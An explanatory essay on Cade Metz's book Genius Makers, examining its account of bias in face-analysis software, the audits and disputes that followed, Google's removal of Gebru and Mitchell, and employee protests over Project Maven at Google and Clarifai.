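# Cade Metz's Genius Makers on AI bias, Project Maven and autonomous weapons

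## The book and its account of ethics inside AI companies

*Genius Makers: The Mavericks Who Brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the World* is a history of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind voice assistants, face recognition and chatbots. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, published it in March 2021. Most of the book is about the scientists who built the technology and the companies that hired them. Two chapters cover people who objected: researchers who found racial and gender bias in image software, and Google employees who opposed work for the Pentagon. Both disputes have continued since the book came out.

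Metz studied English at Duke University, took some computer science courses, and wrote for Wired before joining the Times. In a profile that accompanies Gilbey's *Genius Makers* (2021), a review in Times Higher Education, he recalls growing up on stories about the barcode, including the protesters outside grocery stores who took it for the biblical "sign of the beast". According to Hackford's *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (2021), a report of a talk Metz gave at the Computer History Museum in California, he got the idea for the book in Seoul in 2016, where he watched a program from the AI company DeepMind beat a champion at the board game Go and was struck by the mixture of excitement and sadness in the country.

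Metz drew on more than 400 interviews over eight years, some of them from before he had the idea for the book. In a 2021 podcast interview, Weights & Biases' *Cade Metz*, he said he would get part of a story from one person, take it to the next, and return to the first with what he had learned. The opening story, about a secret auction of a tiny start-up, took him months or even years to piece together, and the price was among the hardest facts to confirm. This method suits questions about who said what in a meeting, but published tests are better evidence than anyone's recollection for determining whether a piece of software treated Black and white faces differently.

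The acknowledgments describe the book as "not about the technology of AI but about the people building it" (p. 314), as quoted in Norman's 2022 review in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*. The book has a prologue and 21 chapters in four parts, according to the contents list on its Barnes & Noble page. Part One, "A New Kind of Machine", follows the few researchers who kept working on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, when most of their field had given up. Part Two, "Who Owns Intelligence?", covers companies' competition to hire those researchers. Part Four, "Humans Are Underrated", covers the prospect of automation and of machines as capable as people.

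The objectors appear in Part Three, "Turmoil", which takes up about sixty pages. Its first chapter, "Deceit", covers fake images and how easily a network can be fooled. A few Post-it notes on a stop sign could make a car miss it (p. 212). "Hubris" turns to China. "Bigotry", the chapter on bias, begins on page 228 under a quotation from a Google Photos user whose friend the service had labelled a gorilla. "Weaponization", on military work, begins on page 239, and "Impotence", on Facebook's struggle with disinformation, on page 251. The chapters on bias and military work together fill 23 pages of a book that has a little over 300 before the acknowledgments.

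### How a neural network learns from examples

Metz explains the technique through its first public demonstration. On 7 July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell researcher, and his Navy colleagues fed white cards into a computer at the United States Weather Bureau. Some cards had a small square on the left and some on the right. At first the machine could not tell them apart, but after another fifty cards it got almost every one right. Rosenblatt called the system a Perceptron.

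He finished a purpose-built version, the Mark I, in 1960. It viewed printed letters through 400 photocells, each of which registered whether one spot on the card was black or white. Every spot had a weight, a number for how much it should count towards the answer. To decide whether a card showed an A, a machine of this kind adds up the weights of the black spots:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀

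Here each w is a weight and each x is 1 for a black spot and 0 for a white one. If the score is high enough, the answer is "A". A technician then told the Mark I whether it was right. The standard correction is to raise the weights of the card's black spots if the machine missed an A, and to lower them if it mistook another letter for an A. To show visitors that the skill was learned, Rosenblatt liked to pull out some wires and reconnect them. The machine then made more mistakes until it had seen enough cards to recover. Modern networks stack many layers of such sums and have far more weights, but they still learn by guessing, receiving a correction and adjusting.

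No one writes down what an A looks like. The weights come from the cards and the technician's verdicts, so people shape the result when they choose the examples, known as training data, and when they label them. Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,000 photographs, 950 of light-skinned people and 50 of dark-skinned people. If the network gets every photograph of a light-skinned person right and every photograph of a dark-skinned person wrong, it still scores 95 per cent. Training reduces the total number of errors, so most of the adjustments improve results for the larger group, and a developer who checks only the total will think the network works well. Algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or more harmful results for some groups than for others, can arise this way without anyone intending it.

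The Los Angeles Times review, *AI's humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021), recounts two such cases from the book. Google software identified Black people as gorillas, and a pornography filter raised far more false alarms over pictures of Black people than of white people. Metz attributes these failures partly to staffing, because the people who select the pictures come from a field that is overwhelmingly white and male in the United States. He made the same argument at the museum, where Hackford reports that he also said the industry's habit of releasing a product and patching it later will not work for AI, which needs testing first.

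A lack of variety among staff explains bias better in a picture collection that a small team assembles than in language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text that nobody reads through beforehand. Metz told Weights & Biases that those models "are inherently biased" because human language is. A more varied team might notice the bias sooner, but it would still be training on the same text.

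Learning from examples also explains why the military wanted consumer companies' technology. A network that finds cats in holiday snaps can learn to find vehicles in drone video if someone supplies labelled footage. That was roughly the purpose of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google's employees opposed. The military had been interested in the technique from the start. The Office of Naval Research paid for the Perceptron, and the Air Force gave Rosenblatt's laboratory a contract in the hope of identifying targets in aerial photographs, as Metz recounts in the chapter that Barnes & Noble excerpts.

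### Idealists and the companies that hired them

In the December 2012 auction described in the prologue, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor who had worked on neural networks for decades, sold his company, which consisted of him and two students, to Google for $44 million. Hinton stopped the bidding because he preferred Google to its rivals, according to Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, the business school's account of its 2025 interview with Metz. Other researchers followed him into industry at very high salaries. They brought the academic custom of publishing their results for anyone to use, and some also sought conditions. DeepMind's founders asked for a ban on military use and an independent ethics board when Google bought the company (p. 116).

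At the museum, Metz observed that although the published work was open to anyone, only a few very large companies and some governments had the data, computing power and money to build on it. He also pointed out that the military had long funded AI research, even in Silicon Valley. He thought a scientist absorbed in a hard technical problem could easily play down what the solution would do to people.

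Metz sees the centre of the book as the conflict between "very idealistic people" and corporate and government forces that, he told Weights & Biases, are "frankly, much bigger than them". He argues that companies exist to promote themselves and resist the idea that they cause problems, so they "push back—or push out" those who challenge them, in Hackford's words. Employees can still lose their jobs for speaking up.

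Metz's leading example in 2021 was Timnit Gebru, a researcher whose clash with Amazon over biased software appears in the book. She later left Google in a dispute over a paper on language models. She said that Google had fired her, which some people at Google denied. Metz treated the two episodes as the same story at different companies, but an important difference is that Amazon could attack her findings but did not employ her. Critics inside a company risk their reputations, as outside critics do, but may also lose their salaries and their access to the systems they are criticising.

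Metz gave a more complicated account in his 2025 Wharton interview. He said Google knew its language models made things up and reflected bias, and held them back for fear of embarrassment. OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT despite similar flaws. The public loved it, and Google had to rush to respond. A company's leaders may thus agree with much of what critics say about a product's flaws and still release it once a competitor has released its own.

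Metz also spoke of a "brain-stretching paradox" in which Elon Musk and the founders of OpenAI were among the loudest voices on the dangers of AI and also among its most aggressive builders. They argued that someone would build it anyway and that they could do it most safely. Metz saw ambition and ego behind this argument. Some of the idealists were now running the companies, which makes it harder to contrast the conscientious scientist with the commercial employer than it was in 2021.

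### Metz's doubts about human-level AI

Several of the people in the book want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. In the spring of 2021 Metz doubted that anyone was near it. Hackford reports from the museum talk that existing systems were "not even close", because they could learn particular skills such as recognising faces but could not reason, or handle uncertainty as a small child does. In the podcast Metz called the dispute "a religious argument", since people with the same knowledge and standing disagreed completely and believers struggled to describe the steps from a machine that plays Go to one that does everything. He accepted that a new technology might prove him wrong at any time. He was more bothered by exaggeration, such as press coverage that left readers expecting self-driving cars within days. He also found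 it hard to see a practical use for GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT.

That assessment is now out of date. In autumn 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied largely on that evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

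### How reviewers read the ethical chapters

"My aim is not to judge," Metz told Weights & Biases. He was pleased that his interviewer read the ending as doubting AGI while a trade reviewer read the book as a case for it. The Los Angeles Times reviewer wrote that Metz treats believers in AGI fairly but "clearly sides" with those who think it is distant or may never come, and who would rather work on the harm AI is doing now. Metz's later remarks fit that reading. At Wharton, he again named bias, invented facts and disinformation as the most urgent risks.

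That preference combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities, and only the forecast has held up poorly. A person misidentified by a face-recognition system suffers the same harm whether AGI is two years away or fifty. But society can no longer leave the larger question of AGI for later.

The Financial Times reviewer, excerpted on the review aggregator Book Marks, had nearly the opposite impression of Metz on AGI, writing that the researchers' ambition to build it went "largely unchallenged" and that some of the most contentious issues were "hardly explored to the depth they deserve". Both reviewers may be right, because Metz mostly reports what people believe and lets other people disagree with them. This can show readers where his sympathies lie without him asking anyone a hard question. *Robotic futures*, Fallows's (2021) review for The New York Times, likewise describes the book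 as more about people than about the technology "or its good and bad effects".

The Financial Times also faulted Metz for not fully explaining the consequences of the "sea of dudes" problem, a nickname for the shortage of women in AI. Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, counts 61 people in the book's "Players" appendix and notes that the seven central ones are all men. Smith wrote in The Washington Post that "people are left out, and contributions are overlooked", though he thought this would bother only readers who already knew the story, and he did not say who was left out.

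Norman complained that many of the people in the book seemed to care little about the damage their work might do and to want only fame and fortune. He wondered whether computer scientists should have compulsory ethics training, as engineers do. His review names a dozen of the builders. It also mentions the exposure of bias in training data, but names none of the researchers who exposed it. That omission may reflect how little impression 23 pages make beside the rest of the book.

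Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, was more satisfied. He had met at least four of the people in the book and recognised them in Metz's portraits. In his view, Metz "doesn't pull his punches" on racist products and clearly explains how the problems arose. He wrote that people who decline to work on weapons might stall some projects, but that individual action alone seemed unlikely to change the overall direction.

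## Bias in image software and the researchers who exposed it

In *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, a New York Times article adapted from *Genius Makers*, Metz (2021) tells the history of biased image software through the people who noticed the bias. Most of them were young, Black and at the start of their careers. Some of his cases rest on one person's experience and others on published measurements.

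### Google Photos and Clarifai

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, followed a link to some snapshots on Google Photos, a new service that sorted pictures into folders by what they showed. One folder, labeled "gorillas", held more than 80 photos he had taken of a Black friend at a concert in Prospect Park. Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. Google responded by removing "gorilla" as a category.

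Deleting the label stopped the insult, but it did not teach the network to tell Black people from gorillas, and it left the service unable to sort pictures of real gorillas. Alciné compared training data to the ingredients of a lasagna, which are hard to fix once the dish is made. He may well have been right that the training data caused the error, although Metz does not report which pictures Google used.

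The cause is clearer in the training data at Clarifai, a New York start-up that sold image-recognition software. In 2017 Deborah Raji, a 21-year-old from Ottawa who worked there, scrolled through the faces the company used to train its facial recognition system. More than 80 per cent of the faces were white, and more than 70 per cent of those were male. She expected the system to work decently on white faces and fail badly on others.

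Clarifai was also building a filter to remove pornography from social networks. The company trained it on thousands of images from pornography sites, labelled "unsafe", and thousands of stock photos, labelled "safe". White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography. As an invented example, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 safe pictures show a Black person and 300 out of 1,000 unsafe ones do. Of the 350 pictures showing a Black person, 300, or 86 per cent, are pornographic. Dark skin therefore helped the filter tell the two sets apart, and it learned to treat a picture of a Black person as probable pornography.

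The filter needed many more ordinary pictures of Black people among the images labelled safe, so that skin colour no longer predicted the label. Collecting more pictures from the same places would have preserved the pattern. Raji saw this at once, but according to Metz her colleagues had not noticed that the data was skewed. Clarifai's chief executive, Matt Zeiler, told Metz that measuring bias "is an important step". Metz gives no error rates for the filter.

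### How "Gender Shades" measured the problem

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the subject in October 2016 when a program for a class project could not find her face. She picked up a white Halloween mask that happened to be on her desk, and the program detected the mask before she had it fully on. She then turned to commercial services for facial analysis, which guess traits such as sex or age from a photo of a face. (Facial recognition is a separate task, in which software identifies the person.)

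Joy Buolamwini worked with Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, on an audit, a test in which outsiders feed a company's product chosen inputs and count the errors for each group. For *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), they needed a new set of photographs because the existing sets contained so few darker-skinned people. In Adience, a standard collection for testing image software, 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin.

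They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and their populations were at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people, including the two authors, labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist settled the skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The authors counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They took each politician's sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only the categories male and female because the products did.

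In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft and IBM and through Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. Each service misidentified people's sex at the following rates.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
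| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The figures in Metz's article, about 21 per cent for Microsoft and 35 for IBM, match the paper. He does not mention Face++, which fits less well with his statement that errors grew as skin got darker, because it did best on darker-skinned men.

Microsoft's results show how much an average can hide. The set contained about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. Multiplying each number by its error rate gives

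271 × 20.8% + 318 × 6.0% + 296 × 1.7% + 385 × 0% ≈ 56 + 19 + 5 + 0 = 80 errors.

Microsoft's software made 80 errors on 1,270 portraits, so the company could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of almost 94 per cent. But 56 of those errors, or 70 per cent, were on darker-skinned women, who made up 21 per cent of the set. A less balanced set would have made the software look even more accurate. In IJB-A, a collection that the US government had released for testing, 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 per cent were lighter-skinned men. If the error rate for each group stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error rate on IJB-A would be about 2.2 per cent, down from 6.3 per cent, but the software would still misclassify one in five darker-skinned women.

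Differences between the parliaments' photographs might have produced the gap, because nearly all the darker-skinned politicians were African and most of the lighter-skinned ones were Nordic. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both groups. Microsoft's software got 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes on these portraits. That makes picture quality an unlikely explanation, although only about 27 of the portraits were of lighter-skinned women.

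It is less certain that skin colour itself confused the software. The authors suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or men's and women's clothing and hairstyles, that were rare in the companies' training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) followed up with experiments on what influences the software's answer. The literature review in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes a finding that skin type has minimal effect by itself. If so, adjusting the brightness of the pictures would achieve little.

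### The second audit and Amazon's objection

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. Raji later joined Buolamwini at MIT, and in August 2018 they ran the portraits through the services again. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to about 4 per cent at Face++, and from 34.7 to 17 per cent at IBM.

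They also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Software from Kairos, a much smaller firm, misclassified 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. In O'Brien's *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (2019), an Associated Press report, Buolamwini expressed surprise that Amazon was about a year behind its competitors.

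It is unclear whether public embarrassment led IBM and Microsoft to improve their software faster. Companies update their software anyway, and nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rates of improvement can't be compared with those of IBM and Microsoft. Both IBM and Microsoft did refer to the audit when they announced their improvements, and IBM's chief scientist for research, Ruchir Puri, told O'Brien that he had answered Buolamwini "pretty much right away". The audit shows that a company could greatly reduce the gap in a few months if it tried.

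IBM's attempt to make its software fairer created another problem. The company built a database of a million faces from pictures that people had uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr without knowing that anyone would use them for this purpose.

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, responded for the company by attacking the study in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which customers mostly use to search photo catalogues, but had drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which uses different technology and training data. He also objected that they had used an old version of Rekognition and had not stated a confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which a user ignores the software's answer. Amazon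 told police to set this threshold at 99 per cent.

The complaint about the version is weak because the researchers tested what customers were using at the time. Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test. Wood reported that Amazon had since tested the new version on more than 12,000 pictures of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. He may have been right, but the post doesn't give error rates by group.

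IBM made its own copy of the photo set and reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 17 per cent in the audit, because it counted only answers in which the software was more than 99 per cent confident. This is a reasonable way to use such a product, but it can hide a disparity. In the first audit, IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would probably discard more of their pictures. The service would then work less well for them because it would more often give no usable answer.

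Amazon's best point was the distinction between analysis and recognition. An error rate for guessing sex is not the rate at which police software picks out the wrong suspect. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made the same distinction in *Note to Press* (2019). It called the two "as different as apple trees and apple sauce" and complained that almost all the coverage had mixed them up.

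In April 2019 about 25 AI researchers answered Amazon in an open letter. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who by then worked together at Google, were behind it, and the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*, they wrote that many specialists regard facial recognition and facial analysis as closely related, and that developers can train analysis software on recognition data. Bias in one was therefore "cause for concern" in the other.

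Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photos show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. The researchers had been right to worry about recognition, although their own audit had not measured it. NIST's results do not establish how Rekognition performed, and Wood had written that outsiders could not download it for testing. He reported that Amazon's own trial, which compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images, produced no false matches at the 99 per cent threshold, but he did not report how often the software missed a true match. Such misses become more common as the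 threshold rises.

Neither kind of test can show what happens after the software gives its answer. Chris Adzima of the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon told O'Brien that Rekognition searched about 350,000 mug shots for the most likely matches and that a person made the final decision, so the computer's bias did not carry over into any action. The open letter warned of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's answer more than it deserves. Someone would have to study the officers' decisions as well as the software to find out who was right about Oregon.

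All these error rates describe products from 2017 to 2019, and they are a poor guide to what companies sell in 2026.

### Police sales and the law

Buolamwini wanted regulation as well as accurate software. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress to stop police from adopting facial recognition until Congress had passed suitable rules. She also gave another answer to Amazon's distinction, arguing that facial analysis needs oversight too. She cited an Intercept investigation which reported that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone and hair colour. The better such a tool works, the more it helps racial profiling, so closing the accuracy gap would not answer this objection.

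In May 2019, San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, also adopted bans. Microsoft said it had refused some sales to police and called for regulation. It backed a law in Washington State that requires public notices where facial recognition is in use and a court order when agencies look for specific people. Metz reports that the company did not support other bills that would have given stronger protection.

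In June 2020 Amazon announced that it would not let police use Rekognition for at least a year, to give Congress time to write rules. Metz describes this directly after the researchers' letter and says that Amazon "backed down". But the announcement came fourteen months after the letter, during nationwide protests over racial justice. IBM left the facial recognition market the same month, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. The audits gave critics a well-documented case against the technology, but the protests probably explain why the three companies acted within weeks of each other. Congress had not taken up the issue when Metz's article appeared the following March.

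### Google's removal of Gebru and Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell had less success with their own employer. They led Google's Ethical AI team, and when Metz told Google's press office about his book in 2018, the office arranged a long interview with Mitchell. By the end of 2020 they were in dispute with Google over a paper they had written with five others, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The name refers to programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. The paper surveyed the known dangers of large language models. Metz says it discussed how such systems, including one behind Google's search engine, can show bias against women and people of colour.

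Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the paper had passed internal review and been submitted to a conference when Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. According to Gebru, her manager read her a document containing criticisms that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually", and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, later told staff that the work was below standard and that the authors had not followed the approval process.

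Gebru offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave after making sure her team was stable. She also emailed a staff group for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. Citing the message to the group as conduct unfit for a manager, Kacholia wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects".

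Google has maintained that Gebru resigned, while she says it fired her. She had offered to leave, but on conditions and at a later date. Google chose an earlier date and gave her behaviour as a reason, so "fired" is the more accurate word.

Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, alleging that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules and taken confidential documents out of the company. Metz says she was looking for material to defend Gebru and had forwarded emails to another account. Both explanations could be true, since she might have broken a security rule while gathering evidence for a colleague.

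Metz does not mark which parts of the article come from the book. Mitchell's dismissal, less than a month before the article appeared, almost certainly came too late for the first edition, and Gebru's departure in early December was a late addition if the book includes it at all. Dean told staff that Google would set strict rules to limit its reviews of sensitive research. Alex Hanna, who was still on the Ethical AI team, told Metz that the company's leaders were "absolutely shooting themselves in the foot".

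## Project Maven and the employees who objected

Two and a half years before Google removed Gebru, its executives gave in to a much larger group of critics on their own staff over Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. Metz covered the project for The New York Times and later wrote about it in the "Weaponization" chapter of *Genius Makers*.

### What the Pentagon wanted

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the military had enormous amounts of data to turn into usable intelligence and that its adversaries were becoming more capable. Maven's first job was to help the analysts who watched drone video in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), using software that would detect objects, classify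 them and alert the analyst. Maven's staff would organise the labelling of footage to train the software, and would add the software to existing military systems in 90-day rounds.

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, there were always more cameras recording than trained people to watch, and nobody reviewed some of the footage, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said that the immediate focus was on 38 classes of object and that the Pentagon needed commercial partners to put the pieces together.

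Labelling a truck can be the first of several steps toward attacking it. CSIS describes the later steps in the Maven Smart System, the platform that now displays the software's results. A yellow box appears around a possible target in live video. The user selects it, and the system proposes aircraft or other weapons within reach, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Before the platform, people moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

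Mistakes at the first step are common when the military is looking for something rare. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are armed pickup trucks. If the software finds 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 vehicles, it will draw 18 correct boxes and 49 wrong ones, so almost three-quarters of its boxes will be wrong. Maven's early detections in the field were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An analyst who examines every box will catch most of these errors, but one who trusts the software might report a farmer's truck as a target.

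### Google's contract and the revolt

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis visited Google in August 2017. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis visits Google Headquarters* lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and cyber-security as the subjects of the visit. Nextgov's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* reports that he spent half a day with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin, who was eager to show how much the company was learning. Google signed the Maven contract about a month later.

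Executives then discussed how to keep AI out of the publicity. Metz, Scott Shane and Daisuke Wakabayashi obtained their emails and published an account in The New York Times on 30 May 2018. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud division, had urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI "at ALL COSTS", saying journalists would use the idea of weaponised AI to damage the company. Fortune's *Controversial Google Military AI Contract Fuels AI Regulation Debate* (2018) credited the three reporters with considerable new detail and concluded that technology companies probably could not be trusted to police themselves.

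The contract's value was also in dispute. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff it was worth $9 million. According to a June 2018 article in Gulf Times, later reports showed that Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reported that the Pentagon had allocated only $16 million to all of Maven for the 2018 fiscal year, so the higher figure must have reflected hopes for later work.

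Maven could also help Google win other government business. Amazon and Microsoft already had certificates that let them hold sensitive or classified data, but Google did not. It lacked an "air gap", a physical separation between one customer's computers and everyone else's. Without it, Google might struggle to win parts of a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $10 billion. Nine engineers refused to build the air gap. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the feature would be postponed.

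The air gap was not especially difficult to build, and Gulf Times noted that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. The refusal mattered more for its effect on colleagues, who admired the engineers and called them the "Group of Nine". Current and former employees described the refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests.

Most staff outside the cloud division learned of Maven only in February 2018, when questions spread on internal message boards. In April employees sent Pichai a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and eventually over 4,000, about 5 per cent of full-time staff. Gizmodo,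 a technology site, reported in May that about a dozen employees had resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and within days the company issued its AI Principles, which ruled out work on weapons.

### The arguments over the work

Google had told Gizmodo in March that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", and Global News repeated the statement when it printed the letter. This was true in the narrow sense that the software labelled objects and did not fire weapons. In 2017, Cukor had also said that AI would not be choosing targets in combat "any time soon". But the Times reported that the same software could improve the targeting of drone strikes. A former Google engineer who later joined the Stop Killer Robots coalition told the Internet Health Report (2022) that a great deal of surveillance and analysis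 goes into every use of a weapon, and that this was the part Google wanted.

The critics had the stronger argument. A company that supplies one step in a process that may end in an air strike can fairly say it does not decide whether to strike, but whether its work is "non-offensive" depends on what the customer does with the result. Later events also count against Google's description. Manson quotes an officer quickly approving the software's findings: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system. Both were talking about much more advanced versions than the one Google worked on.

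Brin defended the contract on other grounds. According to Metz and his colleagues, he told employees that it was better for peace if the world's militaries worked with international companies like Google than if they relied solely on nationalistic defence contractors. This argument would be strong if working with the military gave Google some say over how it used the software. Nobody at Google is reported to have claimed that it did, and a supplier that wanted to avoid publicity probably couldn't have put much pressure on the military.

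Executives also argued that Amazon and Microsoft were already competing for the work, and they were right that Maven would go ahead without Google. That is a good reason to doubt that refusing would protect anyone from drone strikes, but it does not oblige engineers to do work they think is wrong.

Some defence officials called Google "unpatriotic" for leaving the project. General Joe Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that companies were working hard to enter the Chinese market but did not want to work for the American military, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon Tries to Win Hearts and Minds in Silicon Valley*. Google had been experimenting with a censored search engine for China. The criticism has some force against the company, but Google employees had protested against the Chinese project too.

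The most serious argument for Maven is that better intelligence saves lives. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Kraus reports that Maven played no part in the strike. Software that spots people might have helped the crew notice bystanders, but the crew could not have used it to determine whether the man they were following was a terrorist. It is also unclear how much delay Google caused, because its algorithms stayed in use after the protest.

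A Google engineer who had opposed Maven told Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, because software can notice civilians whom a tired analyst misses. He adds that faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk. The net change in civilian deaths depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has published the figures needed to work it out.

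### Clarifai's decision to stay

Clarifai, the start-up whose skewed training data had troubled Raji, joined Maven in the summer of 2017. Three people told Bloomberg that, a few years earlier, its staff had discussed military contracts and the company had decided against them. Matt Zeiler, the founder and chief executive, said he had never ruled them out. He offered financial incentives to the people working on Maven, who numbered about ten.

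In June 2018 Amy Liu, an employee on the project, told Wired about it and alleged that Clarifai had suffered a security breach. Zeiler replied the next day in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He denied that anyone had accessed customers' data and wrote that the purpose of Clarifai's contribution was "to save the lives of soldiers and civilians alike", and that the same technology could help with disaster response and search and rescue. He also wrote that he had told every team member what the work was, and that two people who no longer wanted to do it had moved to other projects. Three former employees told Bloomberg that he had not at first fully explained the work even to the people doing it. Both accounts could be accurate if he explained it fully only later.

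Liz O'Sullivan, Clarifai's director of customer solutions, wrote to Zeiler in January 2019 on behalf of a group of employees and sent the letter to the whole staff. According to KQED, she asked whether Clarifai would tell employees who its customers were, check how those customers used its products, and care if the products hurt people. In the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), she recalls also asking him to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. About a week later, Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably end up in such weapons. O'Sullivan resigned the next day, according to *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019).

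Zeiler did not deny what he had told the meeting. He said that Clarifai would not be building missiles, but that countries such as China were already developing autonomous weapons and the United States had to keep up. He also told Metz, for the March 2019 New York Times article *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?*, that these weapons would save lives because they would be more accurate than weapons under human control. He had defended Maven by arguing that software could help people see better, and he was now using the same argument to justify removing human control. But a weapon that hits its target accurately may still choose the wrong one. O'Sullivan pointed out that software could detect a person but could not tell whether someone had forced that person to work for the enemy.

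She also wrote that technology workers had no way to tell whether Maven would only count things, as the Pentagon said, or become a targeting system for autonomous drones.

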